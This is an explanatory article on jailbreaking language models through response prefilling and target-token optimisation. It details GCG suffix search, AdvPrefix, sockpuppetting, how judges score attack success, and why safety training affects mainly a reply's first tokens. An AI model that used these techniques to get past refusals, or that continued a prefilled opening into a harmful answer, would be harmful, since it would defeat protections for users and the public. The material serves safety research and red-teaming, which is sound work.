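# Response prefilling and target-token losses in attacks on language models

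## What are response prefilling and target-token losses?

In response prefilling, the person or program that sends a request to a language model steers the reply by writing its first words, and the model continues from there. Programmers mostly use prefilling for routine tasks, such as getting data without conversational text. An attacker can use it to start a reply with "Sure, here is" when the model would otherwise have begun with a refusal.

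Target-token losses come from another family of attacks on the same models, in which the attacker searches for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with particular words. Those words are the target tokens, and the loss measures how unlikely the model is to write them. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words into the reply directly. How much this difference matters for safety, and whether a hosted service that permits prefilling takes on a risk that other services avoid, depends on how a model produces a reply.

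### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, usually at random, weighted by these probabilities, then adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. Each new token therefore depends on everything before it. If a reply begins "The three longest rivers are", the next word will very probably be the name of a river, whether the model or someone else wrote those five words.

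A chat model is still a program that continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face stresses in *Chat templates*, a guide to its widely used software library for running models. The conversation a user sees on screen reaches the model as one long string, which the software builds according to a chat template. The caller supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The usual roles are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person asking and "assistant" for the model. The template joins the messages and inserts markers that show where each one begins and whose it is. These markers can differ even between two chat models built from the same base model, and Hugging Face warns that a model performs far worse with the wrong set.

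For example, a user might send the harmless request "Name three European rivers as JSON." (JSON is a plain-text data format that programs can read.) Normally, the message list has one entry, with the role "user" and the request as its content. A response prefill adds a second entry, with the role "assistant" and the unfinished content `{"rivers": [`.

| | List ends with the user's message | List ends with a half-written assistant message |
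|---|---|---|
| Last thing in the string | A marker that opens the assistant's turn | `{"rivers": [` |
| What the model has to continue | An empty reply | A list with its bracket still open |
| Likely first words from the model | "Here are three European rivers" | "Danube" |

The template ends the two lists differently. It ends the ordinary list with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because some models will otherwise continue the user's message instead of answering it. For the prefilled list, the software must omit the marker that normally closes the assistant's message, because the half-written reply would otherwise count as finished. No marker separates the caller's words from the model's inside the assistant's turn.

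### The other meaning of "prefill"

Engineers who run language models use "prefill" in a different sense, and searches for the word will mostly return that sense. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases in handling any request. In the prefill phase, the system processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first output token. In the decode phase, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time.

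During the first phase, the system also computes intermediate results for every input token, called keys and values, and stores them in a cache so that it need not compute them again at each step of the second phase, as *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) explains. If many requests begin with the same system prompt, the system can reuse the stored results across them.

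Prefill in this sense happens every time anybody uses a chatbot, and it affects the speed and cost of a reply but not its wording. Response prefilling is optional and is used specifically to control the wording. *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu et al., 2025), a study of attacks on hosted models, has to distinguish the two senses before describing its method. A response prefill is still part of the input, so the system processes it in the prefill phase with the rest of the prompt. From here on, "prefill" alone means response prefill.

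### What prefilling is for

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recommended prefilling to developers in documentation that was current in 2025. In the code sample in Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks the model for its favourite colour. The prefill starts the model's answer with a statement that an AI assistant has no favourite colour, but that if it had to pick one it would be green. The prefill ends at "because", so the model has to supply the reason.

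A more practical example has Claude extract the name, size, price and colour of a smart-home device from a paragraph of sales copy. Without a prefill, Claude returns the data along with an introductory sentence, a closing list that repeats the data and an offer of further help. With a single opening brace as the prefill, Claude starts with the data and stops when it is complete. The brace sets the format and removes the preamble, because a sentence of small talk is very unlikely to follow an open brace. The returned text doesn't include the brace, so the developer's program has to add it back.

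In another example, Claude is playing Sherlock Holmes, and fifty turns into the conversation the user shows it a muddy shoe and asks what it can deduce about the owner. Without a prefill, Claude drops the character and begins its reply with "As an AI assistant". When the caller begins the reply with "[Sherlock Holmes]", Claude answers as Holmes, addressing Watson and tracing the reddish, iron-rich mud to Hampstead Heath.

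These examples come from a vendor's manual, which gives no success rates for them, but the mechanism is clear enough. Li and colleagues add that developers might prefer a prefill to a written instruction because models often lose track when a prompt contains several constraints, whereas a prefilled opening is already in place. According to the manual, a prefill could not end in a space and did not work when the model's extended thinking mode was on. Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since dropped prefilling from newer models.

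In the Sherlock Holmes case, the model would have opened out of character, but the few characters the caller supplied, a bracketed name, led it to open in character. A prefill attack has much the same form, except that the model would have opened with a refusal and the caller supplies a phrase of agreement instead of a name.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and target tokens

Language models learn to write from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet and some of it objectionable, so developers train them further to decline harmful requests. This is called "refusal training", or "alignment" in the narrow sense used by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. According to Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, this training often teaches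 a model to give high probability to the opening words of a refusal directly after a harmful request. It does not necessarily remove the model's ability to write the harmful answer.

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Early jailbreaks were mostly hand-written prompts that set up a fictional scene or a role. Some told the model to start its reply with "sure", which worked only marginally well, according to Zou and colleagues. They automated the search with a suffix attack, which leaves the user's request unchanged and adds a string of extra tokens, called a suffix. A program adjusts the suffix step by step, and it needs a goal to guide those adjustments.

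Zou and colleagues chose the opening of a compliant reply as the goal of the search: "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the user's request. If the goal were "Sure" alone, the search could succeed with a suffix that told the model to say "Sure", forget the question and tell a joke. They rejected the full harmful answer as a goal because a request has many possible answers, and the attacker's version may be one that the model would hardly ever write. A fixed answer would also tie the suffix to a single request, while they wanted one suffix that would work for many.

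Those opening words are the target tokens. The target-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces them, in order, after a particular prompt. The loss is zero if the model is certain to begin that way, and it grows as the opening becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 6.9. The program tries changes to the suffix and keeps those that lower the loss.

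The loss covers only the opening of the reply. Zou and colleagues assume that a model that has started to comply will continue, and their results suggest that it often does. But a model can also write "Sure, here is" and follow it with a warning, a useless answer or gibberish, and the loss would be just as low. A prefill attack relies on the same assumption but needs no search, because the attacker writes the target tokens directly into the reply. To find out whether either kind of attack has worked, someone has to read the rest of the reply.

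### Attack success rate and the judge

Studies usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which a judge finds that the model complied. The judge is almost always a program because a study may produce many thousands of replies. The rate also depends on the number of attempts per request, because it normally counts requests rather than replies, and one bad reply is enough to make a request a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success, although no single attempt has become more effective.

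The simplest judge matches strings. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a version that counts a reply as a jailbreak if it has at least ten characters, contains none of 30 stock refusal phrases and does not open with an error or block message from the provider. This method is free and instant, but it also counts replies that neither refuse nor answer the request. The alternative is to use a model as the judge, either a classifier trained for the job or a general chat model with written grading instructions.

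Nguyen and colleagues found that string matching and a model judge can give very different success rates for the same attack. One attack they tested translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Across three small models and 50 requests, it succeeded 96.0% of the time by string matching, but only 2.7% of the time according to a chat model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. They report that both methods scored the same replies. When they read 50 of the replies from one model, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The study is small and nobody checked its model judge against independent human labels, but a 93-point gap with such a simple explanation is unlikely to be noise.

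String matching can err in either direction. Li and colleagues used a different kind, which checks the reply for known harmful strings rather than for the absence of a refusal. For a fixed prefill on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it gave a success rate of 66.35%, while a model judge gave 48.65%. On Gemini 2.0 Pro, string matching gave the lower rate, 28.65% against the judge's 36.53%, although they describe it as consistently higher.

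Replacing string matching with a model does not settle the matter, because models disagree with one another. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took 596 replies that human annotators had already labelled and gave them to four model judges. Gao reports each judge's precision (how many of the replies it flagged were harmful according to the annotators) and recall (how many of the harmful ones it caught). From those figures one can work out the success rate that each judge would have reported for the same replies:

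| Judge | Share of the 596 replies counted as harmful |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for the task | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, a chat model | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, a chat model | 3% |

The chat models here are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better ones would probably do better. The classifier also had some advantage because the replies come from the set built to validate it. Even so, a researcher using the last judge in the table would have concluded that the attack failed, while one using the first classifier would have concluded that it succeeded more than half the time.

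Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) are even more pessimistic in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They compared four specialised judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance in many settings. Their sample was hard to judge because the annotators saw only replies that another automated judge had flagged. This excluded the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result is most worrying when an attack makes thousands of attempts per request, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to label a harmless reply harmful.

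Prefill attacks further complicate judging because the attacker writes part of the text being judged. When Gao added one sentence of refusal before harmful replies that the chat-model judges had correctly flagged, between 39% and 88% of the verdicts flipped to harmless, though the harmful text was unchanged. An opening that implies agreement might make a judge more likely to find a reply harmful. Struppek and colleagues guarded against this by showing their two judges only the request and the text the model generated. In their main figures, a reply counts only if both judges find it harmful and one of them also rates its helpfulness at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, their broadest measure allows 115 attempts per request (23 kinds of prefill in five variants each) and needs only one to succeed. They also gave the models 115 attempts without any prefill, so comparing the two conditions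 is fairer than taking either figure alone.

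## How does supplying the target tokens change the attack objective?

A suffix attack has to lower the target-token loss, while a prefill attack skips that step by supplying the tokens directly. The attacker's gain from skipping it depends on what the loss measures and how often a model complies once its response begins with the target tokens.

### The loss, token by token

Take the harmless request "Name three European rivers" with the target "Sure, here are", which is four tokens if the comma counts as one. The probability that a model writes all four in order is the product of four separate probabilities, each of which takes everything before that token as given. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. For a prompt x and target tokens t₁ to tₙ, the loss that Zou and colleagues defined is:

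L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 5%, the comma 90%, "here" 80% and "are" 90%. The loss terms are then about 3.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so "Sure" contributes most of the total loss of 3.4. The model would write the whole opening about 3% of the time.

The 80% for "here" is its probability after "Sure,". To calculate it, the program places "Sure," at the start of the assistant's turn and reads the model's probabilities for the next token, as if a caller had prefilled those characters. This is called teacher forcing, and every term in the loss except the one for "Sure" relies on it. When the attacker uses the suffix, nobody supplies the earlier tokens, so the other probabilities matter only if the model first writes "Sure", which has a 5% chance.

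### How GCG lowers the loss

Zou and colleagues call their search method Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It starts from a meaningless suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, which was 20 tokens long in their experiments. A program can swap one token for another, but it cannot improve a token by changing it slightly, as it could with the brightness of a pixel. GCG therefore uses the gradient, a calculation on the model's parameters, to estimate how much placing each vocabulary token at each position in the suffix would lower the loss.

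These estimates are rough, so the program uses them only to shortlist replacement tokens for each position. It picks several hundred single-token swaps at random from the shortlists, computes the true loss for each and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. After 500 rounds, the attacker takes the suffix with the lowest loss. To get one suffix that works for many requests, the program sums the losses over several requests, each with its own target. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a suffix that GCG had optimised on 25 harmful requests succeeded on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 new ones.

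The loss is a good guide to whether a model will write particular words. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama-2 produce exact strings averaging 16 tokens. GCG reduced the loss to 0.3 and made the model produce 57% of the strings word for word. AutoPrompt, an older search method, reduced the loss to 0.9 and succeeded with 3%. Producing the string was the whole goal of this test, whereas a jailbreak's target string is only the opening of the response the attacker wants.

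### What a low average can hide

Researchers often report the loss as an average per token. An average of 0.55 over ten tokens looks low, but it adds up to 5.5, which means that a model choosing its tokens at random would write that exact opening only about 0.4% of the time. Many experiments use greedy decoding instead, in which the software always takes the likeliest token. A target token then needs only to be likelier than any other, and whether the opening appears depends on how the 5.5 is spread over the ten tokens:

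| | Loss spread evenly | Most of the loss on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the first token | 0.55 | 4.6 |
| Loss on each of the other nine | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the first token | 58% | 1% |
| Probability of each later token | 58% | 90% |
| Exact opening under random sampling | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Exact opening under greedy decoding | Always | Almost never |

With the even spread, every target token has a probability above 50%, so no other token can be more likely. In the lopsided case, the nine later probabilities are high only because teacher forcing has supplied a first token that the model would hardly ever write.

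Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found this lopsided pattern in practice. Among suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat that had a low loss but failed, the loss on the first token was much higher than on the rest. The model tended to begin with a word like "Sorry" and carry on refusing. *Don't Say No* (2024) calls this token shift. Liao and Sun sampled 50 suffixes at every 25th step of a GCG run, and the suffixes with the lowest loss did not have the highest attack success rate.

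In response, Liao and Sun stopped using the loss to choose the final suffix and instead tested every suffix that GCG had tried. On Llama-2, the share of 30 requests with at least one working suffix rose from 20% to 77%. Much of that increase must come from the number of attempts, since each request gets 1,000 steps with 256 candidates each. Even so, they found an average of more than 12,000 different working suffixes for each request they broke, and standard GCG would have discarded all but one.

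### Splitting the chance of compliance in two

The probability of the exact opening can also understate an attack, because a model might comply after "Here's a list" just as readily as after "Sure, here is". To account for this, one can split the chance of compliance according to how the reply begins:

P(comply | prompt) = P(target opening | prompt) × P(comply | prompt, target opening) + the same product for every other opening

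The target-token loss is the negative logarithm of P(target opening | prompt). GCG tries to raise that probability, while a prefill sets it to 1, which makes the loss zero and removes all other openings from the sum that gives the total probability of compliance. Neither method tries to raise P(comply | prompt, target opening), the probability that the model complies once its response starts with the target opening.

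Suppose, for illustration, that without an attack the model writes the target opening 1% of the time, complies in 65% of the replies that begin that way, and complies in 2% of all other replies.

| | Chance of the target opening | Compliance after it | Compliance after other openings | Overall compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 2.6% |
| Suffix attack | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 33.5% |
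| Prefill attack | 1 | 0.65 | Not applicable | 65% |
| Suffix attack, model recovers | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Prefill attack, model recovers | 1 | 0.02 | Not applicable | 2% |

On these assumptions, no suffix could achieve more than 65% with this target, and a prefill achieves 65% without a search. In the last two rows, the developer has trained the model to return to refusal after an opening that implies agreement. The suffix still makes the opening fifty times more likely than before, and the loss is just as low, but both the suffix and prefill attacks now fail because the model refuses after the opening.

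The percentages apply to a single randomly sampled reply. At 2.6%, sampling 26 independent replies without any suffix gives about an even chance that at least one complies. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that researchers overestimate the safety of models when they judge an attack by one greedy reply. They raised the success rates of existing attacks by up to 37 percentage points, with the same computation, by sampling many replies. They also propose an objective with no target tokens, which makes the model's first token as unpredictable as possible and relies on repeated sampling to find an opening that leads to compliance.

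The table assumes that compliance after the opening is 65% with or without a suffix in the prompt. A real suffix can change that rate in either direction, because it stays in the prompt while the model writes the rest of the reply.

### When the opening appears and the answer does not

In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe an attack on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B that failed even though GCG almost fully achieved its objective. GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60%. The model wrote the opening but then completed the reply harmlessly. They call the objective inconsistent, meaning that a better score does not necessarily make the attack stronger.

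In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) investigated how common this is. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelled the replies by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, realistic and on topic. On each model, about 90% of the attacks failed, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. In their main experiment, only 4% of Gemma-2's replies were direct refusals, while 17% broke off or turned into a disclaimer after the opening, and 68% drifted away from the request, for example by treating it as a joke or as a question about a video game.

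Attacks that reached a lower loss did not succeed much more often. In the labelled replies, a lower loss went with fewer direct refusals, but the other two kinds of failure increased by almost as much, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then prefilled the stock opening, which brings the loss to zero and so rules out a weak search as the explanation. Direct refusals disappeared, yet the success rate was not much higher than with GCG. For these models and this strict standard, the loss was a poor objective because the stock opening was a poor predictor of a useful answer.

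They also found the stock opening needlessly hard to elicit, because Llama-3 often begins a reply with "Here" but rarely with "Sure". When they dropped "Sure" from the target and ran GCG again, the final losses were lower and success rates stayed the same or rose slightly.

### AdvPrefix: using prefills to choose the target

Zhu and colleagues still aimed for an opening, but replaced the stock wording with openings that a program selects for each model and request. The program looks for an opening that the model is reasonably likely to write and after which it tends to comply. These two properties match the two probabilities in the split above.

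To measure compliance, the program prefills each candidate opening, has the model complete it 25 times and has a judge count the harmful replies. The candidates come from models that other people have altered to no longer refuse. Measuring compliance with the finished suffix in the prompt would be more accurate, but there is no suffix yet, and running GCG for every candidate would take far too long. The prefill test is a substitute for that measurement, and its results correlated with how well the finished attacks worked over four models and 50 requests.

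The program then adds the logarithm of the opening's probability to 20 times the logarithm of its success rate as a prefill. If the weight were 1, the score would be the logarithm of the product P(target opening | prompt) × P(comply | prompt, target opening), and the program would choose the opening that contributes most to compliance before any attack. A weight of 20 favours compliance so heavily that an opening with twice the prefill success rate of another can score higher even if the model is initially a million times less likely to write it (2^20 is about a million). This weighting makes sense if GCG can make an unlikely opening likely but does little to improve what follows it.

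The method can also target several openings at once. GCG then tries to raise their combined probability, so it no longer matters which of them the model writes. The table shows the success rates of GCG with a 20-token suffix:

| Model | Stock opening as target | One selected opening | Four selected openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13% | 55% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 17% | 45% | 60% |
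| Gemma-2 9B | 11% | 42% | 40% |

The search algorithm is the same in all three columns, so the choice of words alone accounts for the difference. Doubling the length of the suffix gives the search more tokens to adjust, but with the stock opening it did not change the success rate on Llama-3.1 and slightly lowered it on Gemma-2. With selected openings, it raised the rate on every model. The same judge chose the openings and graded the final attacks, which could favour openings that suit that judge. Improvements were similar under three other judges when the attack optimised the whole prompt. Zhu and colleagues add that none of the replies contained materially harmful information that was not already on the internet.

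The attacker needs prefilling only while designing the attack, to find out which openings lead to compliance. This requires a copy of the model or a service that accepts prefills. The finished attack is an ordinary user message, so a service that blocks prefills would not stop it if the attacker had prepared the suffix elsewhere and it worked on the service's model.

Geisler and colleagues went further and dropped the fixed opening as the goal. Their version of GCG is designed to raise P(comply | prompt) itself, the left-hand side of the equation. At each step it collects up to four replies, has a judge score how harmful they are, and changes the suffix to make the more harmful ones more likely and the others less likely. One of the four can still be a stock opening, as a starting point for the search. This method roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B, and raised it from 2% to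 50% on a version of that model with a strong added defence. However, it takes more computation, because the program has to generate and judge replies throughout the search. Zhu and colleagues had considered estimating success by sampling replies but rejected it as too inefficient, because each estimate would take many replies. Geisler and colleagues limited the computation by using only a few replies per step and cutting them off at 128 tokens during the search.

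### Simple prefills against an expensive search

The most direct comparison of prefilling and GCG is in *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026), which tested three open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. The paper tried three prefills for each request, all of which a short program can generate: the stock opening, the same opening followed by a colon and a line break, and a bold heading made from the request. An attack counted as successful if any of the three prefills worked. By that measure, the attack success rate was 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. Without an attack, each model refused more than 93% of the requests.

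On Qwen, the stock opening alone succeeded 61% of the time, and adding the colon and line break raised this to 98%. The same addition had no such effect on the other two models. On Llama, the stock opening was the best single prefill, at 75% or 77% (the paper gives both figures). The three models are similar in size, so scale does not explain the low rate on Gemma.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also ran GCG separately for each of the 100 requests. On Llama and Gemma, it did about as well as sending the request with no attack. The optimisation took roughly 64 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The whole prefill experiment needed no optimisation and took about 7 hours, all spent generating and judging replies.

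The size of the gap depends partly on how weak the paper's GCG baseline was. This was a custom implementation that limited the suffix to ten tokens instead of 20 and stopped the search early when it made no progress. The published success rates the paper lists for GCG on Llama-2-7B range from 23.7% to 88%, and its own results are at the low end of that range. The paper therefore cautions that the gap is relative to its baseline and doesn't measure the best that GCG can do. The finding that simple prefills work well on Llama and Qwen doesn't depend on the baseline.

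The measured success rate of prefilling depends on the judge. Zhu and colleagues saw high failure rates when they prefilled the stock opening on a group of models that included Llama-3.1-8B, yet Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report about 75% success on that model. The most likely explanation is that the two studies define success differently. Zhu's judge rejects incomplete and unrealistic answers, whereas the other judge accepts any reply that gives information helpful to the request, even if the model first refuses. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis checked some of their judge's verdicts by hand but did not measure its accuracy. The studies also used different requests, and Zhu's team selected 50 that were highly harmful.

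### Optimising a string inside the reply

Sockpuppetting, the attack named in the study's title, is a hybrid of the two attacks. A program optimises a string as GCG does, but the attacker places it at the start of the assistant's turn instead of at the end of the user's message. The model still has to write the target tokens that come after the string. The attack therefore needs access to the model's parameters to find the string and prefill access to insert it.

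At first the search produced only noise. The target began with a capital letter, and the program tended to put bracket-like symbols in front of it. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis solved this by removing "Sure" from the target and starting it with a full stop. The optimised string could then express agreement itself, and the target could follow as the next sentence. They optimised one string on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others, using greedy decoding. One version optimised all ten tokens together. A slower "rolling" version optimised one token, then added another and optimised both, and so on up to ten.

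On Llama, the simple version ended with a loss of 1.45 and succeeded on 3 of the 100 requests, while the rolling version ended with a loss of 0.55 and succeeded on 71. The study does not specify whether these losses are totals or averages per token. If 0.55 is a total, the model would write the whole target 58% of the time when sampling at random. If it is an average over ten tokens, the figure would be the 0.4% calculated earlier. Greedy decoding could produce the target reliably in either case, which makes the increase from 3 to 71 successes less surprising.

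On Gemma, both versions reached a loss between 0.5 and 0.55, as low as the best result on Llama, but the success rate was less than half as high. This seems to be because Gemma often wrote something close to the target and then abruptly said that it could not help. All three models sometimes did this, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had the impression that Gemma did it most and Qwen least. The attacks had made the opening about equally likely on Gemma and Llama, but the two models differed in how often they complied after it. The loss is therefore useful for comparing attacks on one model but can be badly misleading when comparing models.

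The rolling version beat the study's standard GCG attack on Llama by 64 percentage points, and the abstract in the conference listing of *Sockpuppetting* presents this as a gain from the new method. The full paper qualifies this claim because the comparison changed the target as well as the method. The sockpuppetting attack used the new target with the full stop, while GCG still used "Sure, here's". Because of a configuration error, the researchers also ran the rolling search in the user's message with the new target, and they kept this run as an experiment. On Gemma, it matched the best sockpuppetting result. On Qwen, the success rate rose from 1% to 57%, though sockpuppetting remained clearly ahead and the original 1% was probably due to a failed search.

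The paper contradicts itself about Llama. The main text lists it among the models where sockpuppetting's advantage nearly disappeared, but the appendix reports that changing the target had almost no effect on Llama, which would mean the attack in the user's message still did far worse than sockpuppetting. The evidence that placing the string in the reply helps is therefore mixed, and in two of the three models much of the apparent gain comes from the wording of the target.

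An attacker who can already prefill gains little from the method on Llama and Qwen, where it never beat the best ordinary prefill. On Gemma, the method reached 31%, compared with 22% for the ordinary prefills. The rolling version needed about 119 hours of optimisation across the three models.

### Do the target tokens cause compliance?

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis consider two explanations for why searching for a suffix that elicits "Sure, here is" should produce harmful answers. The target tokens might be a cause, because once the suffix makes the model write them, the model tends to continue in the same direction. Or they might be a proxy. The suffix would then make the model more likely to comply by some other means, perhaps by working like a human-written role-play prompt, and the higher probability of "Sure, here is" would only be a sign of this.

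The success of ordinary prefills is good evidence for a causal effect, because the opening is the only thing the attacker adds. But suffix attacks sometimes succeed when the model never writes the exact target. Some replies in the study also looked like responses to familiar hand-written jailbreaks. Llama answered one request by offering its instructions in Chinese and then English, although the prompt contained no readable request for that. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suspect that both explanations are partly right but say they cannot separate them with their data.

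One way to separate them is to prefill the opening and test whether a suffix still makes a difference. If the suffix works only by producing the opening, it should add nothing once the opening is there. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, ran this test with more than a thousand GCG suffixes on the small model Gemma2-2B. They prefilled an affirmative opening and compared each suffix with a meaningless one, such as a row of exclamation marks. Many of the GCG suffixes raised the success rate, even though the search had optimised them only to produce an opening, which was now prefilled.

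Ben-Tov and colleagues then investigated how the suffix affects the reply. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and researchers can block it between chosen parts of the text. In attacks that had succeeded, they blocked it from the suffix to the chat-template markers just before the reply. Even with the opening prefilled, this made more than 60% of the successful attacks fail for most suffixes. The suffix evidently changed how the model processed the request, and that change continued to affect the reply after the opening.

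For suffixes like these, the 65% in the worked example would not stay fixed. A suffix and a prefill together could do better than the prefill alone, so the prefill is not always the upper limit that the simplified table suggests. The detailed analysis covers one small model and one kind of suffix attack, with parts repeated on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1. Even so, a safety test that uses only plain prefills could underestimate what an attacker with access to the model's parameters can achieve.

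## Why do the first few tokens decide so much?

Many safety-trained models refuse a request when they write the whole reply themselves, but comply when the reply is started for them with words that imply agreement. In the best-known explanation, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training is often shallow, meaning it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves the model's behaviour after them largely unchanged.

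### Comparing a chat model with its base model

Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Each comes as a base model, trained only to continue text, and a chat model, which its developer also trained to refuse harmful requests. Both date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results come from an earlier generation of safety training.

A jailbroken GPT-3.5 wrote a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. At every position in an answer, the base and chat models each assigned probabilities to the next token, given the request and all the answer's earlier tokens. The difference between the two models' probabilities was measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as the chat model favours tokens that the base model would rarely write. If the chat model is certain to write a token to which the base model gives 1%,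 the divergence is about 4.6.

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the chat and base models was much higher at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than at later ones. After those first tokens, the chat model continued the answer much as the base model would have.

The opposite experiment was to give the base models the start of a refusal. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4, acting as the judge, found harmful:

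| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat models scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied, so an opening of five or six words made the base models almost as safe. A base model can finish a refusal without safety training because, in ordinary text, writers who apologize and decline to do something rarely go on to do it. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to start with an apology. The Llama-2 chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests.

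A further experiment supports the idea that refusals depend on these opening tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the Llama-2 chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty for changing the model's probabilities at the first five tokens and a weak one after that, the rate was 4.6%. Limiting changes to the first five tokens was enough to preserve most refusals, as long as the model wrote those tokens itself.

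### Why training might stop at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the text used in safety training. Developers usually begin with example replies written by people, and nobody writing an example refusal would start it with half a harmful answer. Later, the model writes its own replies and a scoring system rewards or penalises them. By then the model opens with a refusal almost every time, so the scoring system has almost no chance to penalise what follows a harmful opening. In the extreme case, training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero while the rest of the answer remained certain to follow it. The model would pass any test in which it wrote its own opening, but prefilling that one token would make it produce the whole harmful answer.

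That explains why a model might never learn to break off a harmful answer. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, had already proposed why it would tend to continue one. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these objectives can conflict. Wei and colleagues exploited the conflict with ordinary user messages that told the model to start its reply with a particular cheerful sentence. The model writes the sentence because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalises refusing harmless instructions. A refusal straight after such a sentence would be very unusual in the text the model learned from, so the model goes on to answer. A prefill relies only on this tendency to continue, since the caller has already written the sentence.

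GPT-4 answered about seven of 32 harmful requests (22%) under this attack, compared with two (6%) when the required opening was just "Hello!" and one (3%) with no attack. Claude v1.3 answered none in any condition. Wei and colleagues could not inspect either model's training, so they describe their evidence as indirect. They also doubt that larger models will solve the problem. The training method behind InstructGPT, which they describe as the basis for GPT-4, penalises the model for moving too far from its base model, so even safety training helps preserve the tendency to continue text.

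*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this habit to explain why safety training is shallow. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. After the first words of a refusal, the base model can already predict the rest fairly well, so most of the change goes into the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove this for a model that is almost certain of every later token. In real base models (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), they found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. That still gives a loss of about 0.7 on each token, which leaves training something to correct. The proof is therefore best read as an idealised version of an effect that is weaker in practice.

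*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a more general explanation. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that handle them receive corrections from many parts of the training loss, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. This would make every standard training method shallow. But this can't be the full explanation, because the same is true of all training on text, and base models still learn to write long, coherent documents.

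The training method also makes a large difference. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe response, up to position 128. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with one that trains the model in stages. The staged method also made the models more resistant to prefill attacks, as the shallow-alignment account predicts.

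The important tokens also don't have to come first. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) learns to assess a request and write down a decision before it answers. It diverged from the untrained version throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the divergence then faded. This suggests that the opening matters in ordinary chat models because that is where they decide whether to comply.

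### How much does a longer prefill help?

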